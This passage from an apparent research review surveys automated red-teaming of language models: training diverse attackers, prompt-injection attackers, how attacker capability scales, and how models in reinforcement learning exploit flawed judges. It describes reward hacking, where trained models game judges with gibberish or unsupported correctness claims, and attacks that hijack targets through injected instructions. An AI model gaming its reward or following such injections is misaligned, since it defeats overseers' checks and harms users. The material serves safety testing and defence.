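Another approach is to supply the variety from outside. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, a paper from OpenAI, split the work into three parts:

1. A language model writes a long list of goals, or extracts them from existing human attacks. For each goal it also writes a yes-or-no test of success.
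2. The attacker receives one goal with a simple example attack. It earns a reward for passing the goal's test and another for staying fairly close to the example. The examples differ from one another, so staying close to them keeps the attacks apart.
3. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal with its earlier attempts in view. From the second attempt on, it also earns a reward for changing its style.

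To measure style, the method removes the directions in the embeddings that correspond to the goals. If s(x) is what remains of attack x, the style reward for attempt T is

1 − max_t sim(s(x_t), s(x_T)), for all earlier attempts t

Beutel and colleagues multiplied the main rewards, so the attacker couldn't make up for a low score on one with a high score on another. They also had to penalise length, because the attacker could raise its variety score by adding arbitrary text.

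The attackers were about the size of GPT-3.5 and trained against GPT-4 Turbo. The table gives averages over ten attempts per goal for attacks meant to draw unsafe responses. Both variety measures come from embeddings, and higher figures mean more variety.

| Attacker | Success rate | Overall variety | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with one example | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, harm reward only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
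| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Separate goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The full method's success rate was 17 percentage points lower than that of plain reinforcement learning, but its attacks were far more varied. The figures for the curiosity method are uncertain because its success rate varied widely over three training runs. Beutel and colleagues also examined the attacks and found that those from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to a human reader, even though the method's variety score was several times that of plain reinforcement learning.

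The attackers largely ignored their assigned goals. Judged by the tests for those goals, the single-attempt version succeeded 15% of the time and the two multi-attempt versions 3%. Most of the successful attacks therefore drew something unsafe from the target, but not what the attacker had been asked for. This may be because the reward averaged the goal's test with a general harm score, so an attacker that ignored its goal could still earn half of the success reward. Multiplying the two scores, as Wang and colleagues did with harm and category, would make ignoring the goal much less rewarding.

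Beutel and colleagues' experiment on *indirect prompt injection* supports this explanation. In these attacks, the attacker hides instructions in material the target reads, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't request. No general harm score fits such attacks, so the goal's test was the only measure of success. The prompted attacker succeeded 2% of the time, and the one with the style reward 35%. Their overall variety was nearly the same (0.20 against 0.23).

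### Sampling in proportion to reward

A novelty bonus works against a reward that still favours the single best attack. *Generative flow networks* (GFlowNets) change the objective itself. They train a model to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

p(x) = R(x) / Z

where Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. For the three outputs in the previous section, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.9, Z is 2.8 and the shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, whereas training with the weak penalty (b = 0.02) gave the first output 99%.

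Nobody can add up the rewards of every possible prompt, so the standard method learns an estimate of Z during training and minimises

(log Z + log p(x) − log R(x))²

Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, argue that poor estimates of Z make training unstable and can lead to the very collapse that GFlowNets should prevent. Their version compares two prompts at a time, so that Z cancels out:

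[log(p(x₁) / p(x₂)) − log(R(x₁) / R(x₂))]²

In the example, this loss is about 24 for the first two outputs of the model with the weak penalty, and zero when their shares are 36% and 32%. Kwon and colleagues prove that both methods have the same ideal result, as long as every prompt has some reward and some chance of appearing.

Sampling in proportion to reward can waste attempts on weak attacks. If there were also 1,000 nearly useless outputs, each with a reward of 0.01, the three outputs would make up only 22% of the samples. Squaring every reward before training would raise this to 96%, while keeping the three shares fairly even at 37%, 30% and 30%.

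It also balances samples across outputs rather than across the flaws they exploit. Suppose the first output had 1,000 equally good wordings, including the original, that all exploited the same flaw. A model that had learned its objective perfectly would then exploit that flaw in 99.8% of its samples and each of the other two in 0.1%.

Zhao and colleagues also object that a GFlowNet has no incentive to look for kinds of attack it has never found. They note that the first GFlowNet attacker began with 3,003 toxic prompts from existing collections. Kwon and colleagues' attacker also learned from existing collections before its main training.

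Kwon and colleagues drew 1,024 attacks from each method against Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. To count *unique attacks*, they grouped the successful ones by embedding similarity and counted the groups. The figures are averages over three trials, and the number of successful attacks is calculated from the success rate.

| Attacker | Success rate | Successful attacks | Unique attacks |
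|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted with examples | 2.5% | 26 | 21 |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 91.7% | 939 | 3 |
| PPO with curiosity reward | 36.8% | 376 | 4 |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 677 | 33 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 75 | 75 |
| Standard GFlowNet | 93.8% | 960 | 18 |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 948 | 134 |

The attacker trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, had 36 times as many successes as the prompted attacker, but the prompted attacker found seven times as many unique attacks. This is a clear example of a weaker searcher finding more variety than a stronger one. Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker trained on other targets, shows the same pattern.

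Stable-GFlowNet had both high success and high variety, so the trade-off Perez and colleagues found can be avoided. Much of the gain came from filtering out gibberish. Without any filter, the standard and pairwise versions both found no unique attacks, because they learned to write nonsense that the classifier scored as slightly toxic. A penalty for diverging from the starting model raised the counts to 14 for the standard version and 20 for the pairwise one. Kwon and colleagues replaced the penalty with a filter that gives no reward to prompts whose least likely words are too improbable, which raised the counts to 67 and 108. Ignoring pairs with nearly equal rewards, whose differences may be noise, raised the pairwise count to 121.

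Stable-GFlowNet's lead over the prompted attacker narrowed on models not used in training. On gpt-oss-20B, Stable-GFlowNet found 90 unique attacks on average, though with wide variation between trials, while the prompted attacker found 78 and the standard GFlowNet found six. A developer who wants to test many models might therefore get most of the variety from prompting, without training an attacker.

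Kwon and colleagues also tested whether training a target to refuse attacks from one method protects it against those from another. The table gives success rates for three attackers against four versions of the target.

| Attacker | Target trained on standard GFlowNet attacks | On Jailbreak-R1 attacks | On Rainbow Teaming attacks | On Stable-GFlowNet attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GFlowNet | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
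| Rainbow Teaming | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Defending against Stable-GFlowNet's attacks stopped nearly all of the standard GFlowNet's attacks, but defending against the standard GFlowNet's attacks left 22.5% of Stable-GFlowNet's working. The two methods produced almost the same number of successful attacks, so quantity alone doesn't explain the difference. This is better evidence for the value of variety than the sampling experiment by Hajra and colleagues, which couldn't rule out quantity as the explanation.

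But the number of unique attacks was a poor predictor of the strength of the defence. Training the target on the standard GFlowNet's 18 unique attacks made it more resistant to Stable-GFlowNet than training it on Jailbreak-R1's 75 or Rainbow Teaming's 33. This may be because the two GFlowNets generate similar attacks, or because groups of similar embeddings don't correspond very well to distinct flaws.

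The target may still be unsafe despite the low rates in the last column. A new search might succeed, as one did after similar training against Rainbow Teaming's prompts.

### Measuring variety during training

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the loss of variety through training. A Qwen2.5 attacker with 14 billion parameters and a Phi-4-mini target took turns learning, the attacker to succeed and the target to refuse. The attacker's reward depended only on success. Tava measured *attack diversity retention*, which compares the trained attacker's variety with that of the untrained one:

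ADR = Σ_b d_b(trained) / Σ_b d_b(untrained)

Here b is a harmful behaviour the attacker tries to draw out, and d_b is the average distance between the embeddings of the attacks it writes for b. A value of 1 means no change, and 0.75 means a loss of one quarter.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retention after 12 rounds | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| The same, comparing attacks of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
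| First-attempt success before training | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| First-attempt success after 12 rounds | 85% | 58% | 77% |

Tava measured success against the original target, so the attackers' improvement doesn't depend on how the target changed. Variety didn't fall immediately, and in two runs it rose to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting level before falling. A developer could therefore stop training early to keep more variety, although the attackers were also weaker then. At the fourth round, variety was between 0.79 and 1.08 times its starting level, and first-attempt success was between 4% and 42%.

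Longer attacks tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attacks grew longer during training. Comparing attacks of similar length reduces the measured loss of diversity to about 30%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing some of the results, which makes the reported confidence intervals too optimistic. All three runs used the same training method, so they can't show whether the loss came from training the target alongside the attacker or would have happened anyway.

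The diversity measure includes failed attacks, and nearly all of the untrained attacker's attacks failed. As with the reasoning models, losing variety among failures may do no harm. Given eight attempts at each of the 26 test behaviours, the untrained attackers succeeded on 15% to 23% of them, and the trained attackers succeeded on all of them. However, training also made the attacks on each behaviour more alike. Whether this counts as better coverage depends on whether the developer wants a list of unsafe topics or of weaknesses in the safety training.

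In the NVIDIA paper *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss of diversity. They trained Qwen3-8B to write attacks for many goals, including obtaining code for malware. Every instruction to the attacker named a specific example of the goal and a way to disguise the request. Training raised average success on the familiar goals from 34% to 85%. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were only slightly more varied than those of the best trained models.

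The more successful trained models also wrote more varied attacks. This may be because the instructions already contained much of the variety, so a model that followed them well improved in both success and variety. Tava's attacker, by contrast, had to choose its own strategies. Padmakumar and colleagues had earlier trained an attacker on a single goal, with a simple detector as the reward. That attacker typically wrote simpler attacks and exploited the detector more often.

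They also tried a reward for variety. In one configuration, it increased variety and success on unfamiliar goals, with a small loss on familiar ones. In another, which had worked best without the reward, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. Each result comes from a single run, so it isn't clear how often training would collapse. The reward compared each new attack with a fixed set of attacks from the untrained model, not with the attacker's own recent attacks. In principle, an attacker could therefore have earned the reward by repeating one unusual attack.

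### New wording for the same strategy

An attacker can exploit a reward for variety. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied two existing methods for training attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on indirect prompt injection. RL-Hammer can reward different wording or distant embeddings, and PISmith encourages entropy. According to RL-Hammer's developers, its attacker satisfied the variety rewards by changing capitalization, rewording sentences or adding irrelevant text at the start, while using the same strategy to take over the target.

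Embedding scores can miss this repetition because they compare whole texts. Two injections might exploit the same weakness by falsely stating that the user's task is already complete, one to trigger a payment and the other to trigger an email. The names, amounts and addresses would make the two texts look different. Two injections that request the same payment could also look alike while exploiting different weaknesses.

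To compare strategies directly, He and colleagues have a language model explain how each successful injection redirects the target, leaving out the details of the task. An algorithm then reduces these explanations to a dictionary of recurring strategies. For a new injection, another language model rates how fully the dictionary explains it, which gives a score E from 0 to 1. The reward for covering a new strategy is

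success × (1 − E)

where success is 1 or 0. Rewording a known strategy therefore earns almost nothing, and neither does an unusual injection that fails. The method regularly adds new strategies to the dictionary and keeps the old ones, so the attacker can't profit by returning to an earlier strategy.

He and colleagues used the same score to test RL-Hammer and PISmith. It measures how well a dictionary built from an attacker's successes explains a separate set of published attacks, so it should keep rising if the attacker keeps finding new strategies. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off near 0.20, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the first 50 training steps. PIPETTE's own attacker later reached about 0.60. The published attacks all belonged to one family, so the scores cover only a small part of what an attacker might find.

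They then trained target models to resist the injections each method had found. The next table includes the highest success rate among three kinds of attack not used in this training.

| Target and attacker | Tasks with a successful injection | Successful injections | Highest success after reinforcement learning | Highest success after supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer | 33% | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
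| Qwen3-4B, PISmith | 69% | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE | 71% | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RL-Hammer | 25% | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PISmith | 27% | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PIPETTE | 41% | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

PISmith found successful injections for twice as many tasks as RL-Hammer on Qwen3-4B, but its data led to a much weaker defence under reinforcement learning. He et al. point out that PISmith's data gave the worse defence in three of the four comparisons, but the test had only 40 tasks, so the other three differences amount to one or two tasks each. PIPETTE's data led to the best defence in all four comparisons, although it also contained the most injections, which may explain some of the improvement.

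The finding casts some doubt on the other measurements in this section. Stable-GFlowNet's 134 unique attacks could include the same strategy applied to many topics. Runs with the same diversity retention can also differ in strategy. Tava's first and third runs both ended at 0.63, but by the last update 79% of the first run's successes used hypothetical framing, while the third run's were spread over four main strategies. Tava assigned these labels automatically, again with embeddings, so they are approximate.

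PIPETTE's score relies on one language model to describe strategies and another to judge whether they are new, so an attacker could learn to write injections that these models describe or judge incorrectly, just as it learned to raise the earlier scores by rewording. Another way to measure variety is to train a target on the attacks and then test it with unfamiliar ones. This takes more compute, but rewording alone is unlikely to improve the result.

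## Six hundred pairs of attackers and targets: the evidence for capability

In several of the experiments above, a weaker attacker found more kinds of attack than a stronger one, which is only possible if the weaker attacker succeeds at least some of the time. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) measured how success depends on the capabilities of both attacker and target, using more than 600 pairings of 22 attackers with 29 targets. More capable models were better attackers and, with a few exceptions, harder targets.

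### How the study worked

The attackers were open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families. The targets also included closed models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Panfilov and colleagues removed the attackers' refusals so that unwillingness to attack wouldn't look like a lack of skill.

The attackers all pursued the same 50 harmful behaviours, taken from a standard list called HarmBench. They used four methods:

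- *PAIR* is the prompt-refining method that Samvelyan and colleagues compared with Rainbow Teaming.
- *TAP* writes several versions at a time and develops the two most promising.
- *Crescendo* works up to the harmful request over several turns of conversation.
- *PAP* tries 25 persuasion strategies picked at random from a list of 40, without learning from its failures.

Each method had 24 or 25 attempts per behaviour, and a behaviour counted as a success if any attempt worked. An attempt that didn't follow the method's required format counted as a failure. For each pair, Panfilov and colleagues took the success rate of the best method rather than counting the behaviours that at least one method achieved, so the main results can't show whether different methods succeeded on different behaviours.

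The researchers lacked the resources to run every method on every pair. For example, they left the weakest attackers out of the Crescendo tests and used only the strongest ones when testing TAP on closed models. Stronger attackers' best results therefore came from a larger set of methods, which probably exaggerates their lead a little.

### The capability gap

The study measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from physics to law. An attacker's average success rose almost linearly with its MMLU-Pro score. The rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings match exactly, was above 0.88 according to the paper's introduction and above 0.84 according to its results section. The correlation was 0.67 with PAIR alone on a smaller set of pairs, and 0.62 on a second list of harmful requests.

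For each target, Panfilov and colleagues also recorded the highest success rate that any attacker achieved. This rate fell slowly as the target's score approached that of the strongest attacker, about 0.62, and steeply once the target's score was higher. An S-shaped curve accounted for 83% of the variation among targets when four early Llama models (Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B, and Llama 3 8B) were excluded. These four resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted, probably because of their safety training.

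To combine the two trends, the study defines the *capability gap* between an attacker and a target as

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score), where logit(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

The logit stretches both ends of the scale. A rise from 0.89 to 0.99 counts as 2.5, while a rise from 0.20 to 0.30 counts as only 0.5. For each target, the study then fits a straight line:

logit(success rate) = k·δ + b

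The line becomes an S-shaped curve when converted back to success rates. The slope k measures how much the attacker's capability matters, and b measures how vulnerable the target is to an attacker with the same score. The median slope was 1.73, so raising the gap by one multiplies the odds of success by about 5.6. No attacker succeeded on more than 20% of behaviours when the gap was below −3.5, which is roughly the gap between an attacker that scores 0.21 and a target that scores 0.90.

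The next table applies the paper's fitted lines to two targets. These particular fits use only PAIR, Crescendo and direct requests.

| Attacker | Attacker's score | Predicted success against Qwen2.5-72B (score 0.63) | Predicted success against Llama 3.1 8B (score 0.41) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.62 | 94% | 69% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.40 | 71% | 38% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.21 | 27% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.15 | 14% | 8% |

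The stronger attacker does better in both columns, but Llama 3.1 8B is the harder target for all four attackers, even though it is much less capable than Qwen2.5-72B. A target's resistance evidently depends a good deal on its safety training, so the capability gap between attacker and target predicts which attacker will do best on a given target better than it predicts which target is safest.

Panfilov and colleagues assumed from the start that a weak attacker shouldn't outperform a much stronger one. Their fitting method didn't force the slope to be positive, but it was positive for all 27 targets whose fits they list. The fits were poorest for some of the most capable targets, explaining only about 30% of the variation in success rates for o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with about 80% for most Qwen models.

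Attack success correlated most strongly with scores in social sciences such as psychology, and less with scores in science and engineering. This makes sense for methods that rely heavily on persuasion. The ranking of attackers might therefore not carry over to searchers that look for bugs in a verifier's code.

### When variety can't help

If a weak attacker has no chance of finding any of a strong target's flaws, its variety is useless, however many attempts it makes. In that case, a developer with a fixed budget should spend it all on the strongest attacker available.

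Newer models show a similar pattern. In the Google DeepMind report *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) tested four Gemini attackers on 100 prompt injection scenarios. The table gives the share of scenarios in which each attacker succeeded within 150 queries.

| Attacker | Average over seven targets | Against Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
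| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 58% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 77% | 13% |

Against the strongest target, the three weaker attackers found no failures, so adding them to Gemini 4 Argon would have gained nothing. A developer who tested with only those three might have concluded that the target was safe.

The weaker attackers that scored zero might, however, have found something with more queries, since Gemini 4 Argon's success against itself rose from 13% to 34% when it could make up to 320. In a further comparison, two weaker attackers, the open-weight models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, each succeeded within 150 queries in about 3% of scenarios against Gemini 4 Argon. Kurakin and colleagues don't report whether Gemini 4 Argon itself had missed any of these scenarios.

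Attacking skill can also come from specialized training, not just general capability. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's specially trained attacker found more working attacks than either a prompted GPT-5.5 or human red teamers in the same scenarios. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that if training can turn a weak model into a strong attacker, a capability gap based on MMLU-Pro scores would not reflect the change.

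### How a weaker attacker could still add flaws

Average success can rise with capability even if a weaker attacker finds flaws that a stronger one misses. Suppose a target has four flaws, and three attackers have these chances of finding each one on a single attempt:

| Attacker | Flaw 1 | Flaw 2 | Flaw 3 | Flaw 4 | Success rate | Expected distinct flaws in 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
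| Weak | 2% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 6% | 1.5 |
| Medium | 10% | 5% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 2.3 |
| Strong | 30% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 50% | 2.9 |

Success and coverage both rise with capability, so the strong attacker is the best choice if the developer can use only one. But splitting the 50 attempts evenly between the strong and weak attackers finds 3.3 flaws on average, because only the weak attacker is likely to find the fourth flaw. If the weak attacker could find only the first flaw, the same split would find 2.7, fewer than the strong attacker would find alone.

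The weak attacker's value therefore depends on how much its findings overlap with the strong attacker's. Panfilov and colleagues don't report this overlap, and their correlations fit either version of the example.

The strong attacker's success rate limits how much a weaker attacker can add on a fixed list of goals. If the strong attacker achieves 47 of 50 behaviours, any other attacker can add at most three. But a behaviour, like a cell in Rainbow Teaming's grid, can correspond to more than one flaw. Suppose a weak attacker achieved five of the 47 through a flaw that the strong attacker never used. The total would not rise, but fixing only the flaws the strong attacker used would leave those five behaviours possible.

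A fixed list of goals has the same limitation as a fixed grid. The attackers in this study had to pursue assigned goals, whereas Perez and colleagues' attackers could choose what to ask. The study therefore provides little evidence about which attackers would be best at finding an unexpected kind of harm.

One result in the study does favour variety. TAP was the best method overall and PAP the least effective, but PAP tended to do better on targets with stronger safeguards. PAP is also the method that tries many strategies without refining any of them. A developer who kept only the method with the best average would have lost the one that worked best on some of the hardest targets. This result compares methods, though, and doesn't show that weaker models have the same advantage.

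Human testers may also be useful. Panfilov and colleagues forecast that people will become less effective attackers as models overtake them, treating a human as an attacker with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898. But they also cite earlier work in which people discovered strategies that automated methods don't usually produce and that worked on many models. Human testers often miss the unnatural-looking inputs that optimisation algorithms find.

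### Measuring the overlap

*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) provides some evidence on how much attackers overlap. Four reasoning models held ten-turn conversations with nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests. A request counted as a success if at least one target gave a response with the maximum harm score.

| Attacker | Successful requests, out of 70 |
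|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 |
| Grok 3 Mini | 61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 |
| All four together | 68 |

Between them, the other three attackers succeeded on five requests that DeepSeek-R1 missed. But the four attackers together held four times as many conversations as DeepSeek-R1 alone, so DeepSeek-R1 might have succeeded on some of the five with more tries. The attackers also seem to have struggled with some of the same requests. If their failures had been unrelated, we would expect all four to fail on about 0.2 requests, but they all failed on two. This is only weak evidence of a shared weakness, because there were so few requests.

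In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) kept the attacker the same and varied its instructions. The attacker, Llama 3.1 8B, used PAIR on 100 HarmBench behaviours with three templates, each calling for a different style of persuasion. For each target, they compared the best template's success rate with the *union*, the share of behaviours on which at least one template worked.

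| Target | Best template, one round | All three, one round each | Best template, three rounds | All three, three rounds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 48% | 69% | 88% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 35% | 66% | 75% | 93% |

The two weaker templates succeeded on behaviours that the best one missed. After three rounds, they added 19 percentage points on Mistral 7B and 18 on Qwen3 0.6B.

But the union also uses three times as many attempts. One round with each template takes the same number of attempts as three rounds with the best template, and the best template did better on both targets (69% against 48%, and 75% against 66%). With few attempts, improving a good attack therefore worked better than trying several styles once. This may change with more attempts, because a single template could run out of behaviours it can achieve. Maple and colleagues didn't give the best template nine rounds,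 which would be the fair comparison for the last column.

### Willingness to attack

Qwen3 235B scored low in the Hagendorff experiment partly because it often revealed its plans to the target and sometimes tried to prevent the attack. DeepSeek-R1 sometimes refused to continue once the target had begun to give harmful answers. Unlike Panfilov and colleagues, Hagendorff and colleagues left the models' refusals in place, so their ranking reflects willingness to attack as well as skill.

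Refusals can even reverse the expected order. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) used one language model to write harmful instructions and another, the verifier, to predict how many of six small targets would respond harmfully. They tried three attackers on a dataset of 50,000 entries and kept the instructions predicted to draw harmful responses from at least five targets.

| Attacker | Usable instructions |
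|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4,512 |
| Mistral Large | 1,944 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0 |

Size can't explain the difference between Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Diao and colleagues attribute Llama's zero to its stronger safety training and note that their method needs an attacker with weaker safety training. It is less clear why Mistral 7B produced more than twice as many usable instructions as the much larger Mistral Large. In a separate test, the two Mistral models rewrote 50,000 instructions that had scored zero. Mistral 7B again produced more usable ones, although its lead narrowed from 1,628 against 618 in the first round to 1,194 against 613 in the third.

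These counts are predictions, and the verifier makes many mistakes. When it only had to identify instructions that worked on more than three of the six targets, about a third of its picks were wrong. The counts also don't measure coverage.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) also reports refusals by a Llama attacker. Llama 3.1 8B refused about 25% of the time when asked to write attacks. Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters refused less than 0.11% of the time, so the difference was between model families rather than sizes.

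If an attacker refuses a share f of requests and otherwise succeeds with probability s, its measured success per attempt is (1 − f)·s. An attacker with s = 60% that refuses 80% of the time would score 12%, below an attacker with s = 20% that never refuses. Panfilov and colleagues' ranking therefore applies to attackers that don't refuse. A developer who uses ordinary commercial models may get more successful attacks from a smaller model that refuses less often. That would be a good reason to include the smaller model in a search, but it wouldn't show that the model finds different flaws.

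## Which loopholes a model in training finds first

The attackers in the previous section looked for failures on purpose. A model trained by reinforcement learning can find loopholes without trying to, because training makes every rewarded response more likely. Training is therefore also a search, but the model can exploit a loophole only if it happens to sample a response that triggers it. If a judge always accepted a certain nonsense answer, the flaw would do no harm in a training run where the model never wrote that answer.

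This may explain an odd result that Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reported in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They trained a model on mathematics problems, using language-model judges to compare its answers with reference answers. One judge had been fine-tuned for the task and was more accurate than the general-purpose model it came from. The original often accepted nonsense answers in direct tests, but the model in training exploited the fine-tuned judge and not the original. Developers evidently can't predict from a list of a judge's flaws which ones a model will exploit.

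### Exposure

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine how often the model produces a pattern with how often the judge accepts it. They call the result the pattern's *exposure*:

exposure = N · p · a

where N is the number of responses per training step, p is the share of the model's responses that show the pattern, and a is the share of those responses that the judge wrongly accepts. Exposure is the number of wrongly rewarded responses to expect per step. Suppose a model writes 256 responses per step, and two patterns could fool its judge.

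| | Share of responses | Acceptance rate | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 2% | 0.61 | 3.1 |
| Pattern B | 0.5% | 0.90 | 1.2 |

Pattern B is the worse flaw in the judge, but the model collects rewards from pattern A more than twice as fast. If exploitation rises sharply after a roughly fixed number of rewards, the model will exploit A first.

Lyu and colleagues tested this by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems for 300 steps, with a judge as the only source of reward. They studied 14 known patterns, including stray punctuation, gibberish, openings that introduce reasoning but contain none, and unsupported claims that the answer is correct. They measured how often each of seven judges accepted each pattern on 471 problems. One judge accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of the problems, while others accepted several on more than half.

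The model produced these patterns naturally in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so even a judge that accepted them all would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore planted the patterns by fine-tuning the model on examples of them before reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the fine-tuning examples, and these shares rotated across three starting models. This made how often the model produced a pattern independent of how often judges accepted it.

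Of the 36 main runs, 33 had planted patterns. A pattern counted as exploited when the share of test answers that used it to fool the judge had risen by at least five percentage points in two successive checks. This happened in 12 runs, all with planted patterns. The table shows how often each measure picked out the pattern that the model exploited first. It also includes ten further runs in which Lyu and colleagues recorded their predictions before training.

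| Highest-ranked pattern by | Main runs with exploitation (12) | Runs with only two planted patterns (6) | Runs with one pattern blocked (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Acceptance rate | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Share of responses | 2 | 4 | 2 |

In five of the 12 main runs, the first pattern the model exploited was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the model produced most often. The 12 runs came from three starting models, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent runs would. The last two columns exaggerate the weakness of the simpler measures, because Lyu and colleagues chose those runs to make the measures disagree.

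Acceptance rate was nearly as good as exposure at predicting which patterns the model would exploit at all. In the runs on the four main judges, a randomly chosen exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one 97.4% of the time, and a higher acceptance rate 93.7% of the time. A developer who tests only the judge can therefore draw up a good list of likely exploits, but needs to sample the model to predict which it will find first. Lyu and colleagues sampled only 4,000 responses for each starting model and set of problems, about 5% of the number in a training run.

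The judge's overall accuracy did not help predict whether models would exploit it. This experiment included both judges from the earlier puzzle. The more accurate one accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. On hard problems, the same three starting models exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the original in only one, consistent with the patterns' exposures.

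### Repairing one loophole at a time

The runs with a blocked pattern simulate what happens when a developer repairs one flaw and trains again. In two of them, Lyu and colleagues blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the model exploited the same pattern first as before. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the model had exploited first, and it exploited a different one instead, starting only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other. Repairing the flaw with the highest exposure therefore worked better, but the delay was so short that a developer may do better to fix several flaws together.

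The number of errors a repair removes is a poor guide to its value. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, each with a verifier that accepted the right answer and one wrong one. They varied how many problems accepted the same wrong answer. When each problem accepted a different wrong answer, wrong answers fell from about 13% of the rewarded answers to 2.5%. When all 64 accepted the same one, they averaged 16%.

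This happens because all the problems train the same parameters. If only one problem accepts a wrong answer, the model is penalised for giving it on the other 63. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own parameters, the number of problems that shared an answer no longer mattered. Two repairs that removed the same number of verifier errors led to models whose true accuracy differed by up to 38 percentage points. The 16% figure is uncertain because the ten runs ranged from 2% to 56%, but the difference between widely and narrowly accepted answers held at every learning rate where training was stable.

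### Why hard problems mattered

Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation in 12 runs, all on hard problems, which the model had solved once or twice in eight attempts before training. Easy problems were those it had solved five to seven times. In 12 pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set, the model exploited the judge on the hard set in seven pairs and on the easy set in none.

The judges accepted the patterns equally often on hard and easy problems. The difference comes from the advantages that GRPO assigns within each group of responses. An exploit's advantage is 2.47 if it is the only one of eight responses to earn a reward, but only 0.35 if it is one of seven. Early in training, the three vulnerable main judges accepted about 21% of responses on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, so an accepted exploit's advantage was about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

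An exploit also loses ground each time the judge rejects it. If the judge accepts a share q of all responses, the expected advantage of a pattern is roughly

(a − q) / √(q(1 − q))

For a pattern with an acceptance rate of 0.61, this is about 0.98 on the hard problems and −0.06 on the easy ones, so the pattern would spread on the hard problems and slowly decline on the easy ones. This also explains the one wrong prediction in the runs with a blocked pattern. The judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time, compared with 26% for responses in general, so the pattern gained almost nothing. The hard and easy problems came partly from different sources, though, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference between them.

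Easy tasks don't protect against every kind of exploit. Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes experiments in which a one-billion-parameter model earned a hidden bonus for using an unrelated word while following writing instructions. The word appeared in half of the responses after 38 steps when the instructions were nearly impossible to satisfy, after 47 to 51 steps when they were trivial, and after 58 to 77 steps when the model could gradually improve at the task. On a trivial task, every response already earns the full ordinary reward, so only the bonus makes one score higher than another. In the experiment by Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, an exploit earned no more than a correct answer.

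### Later takeovers

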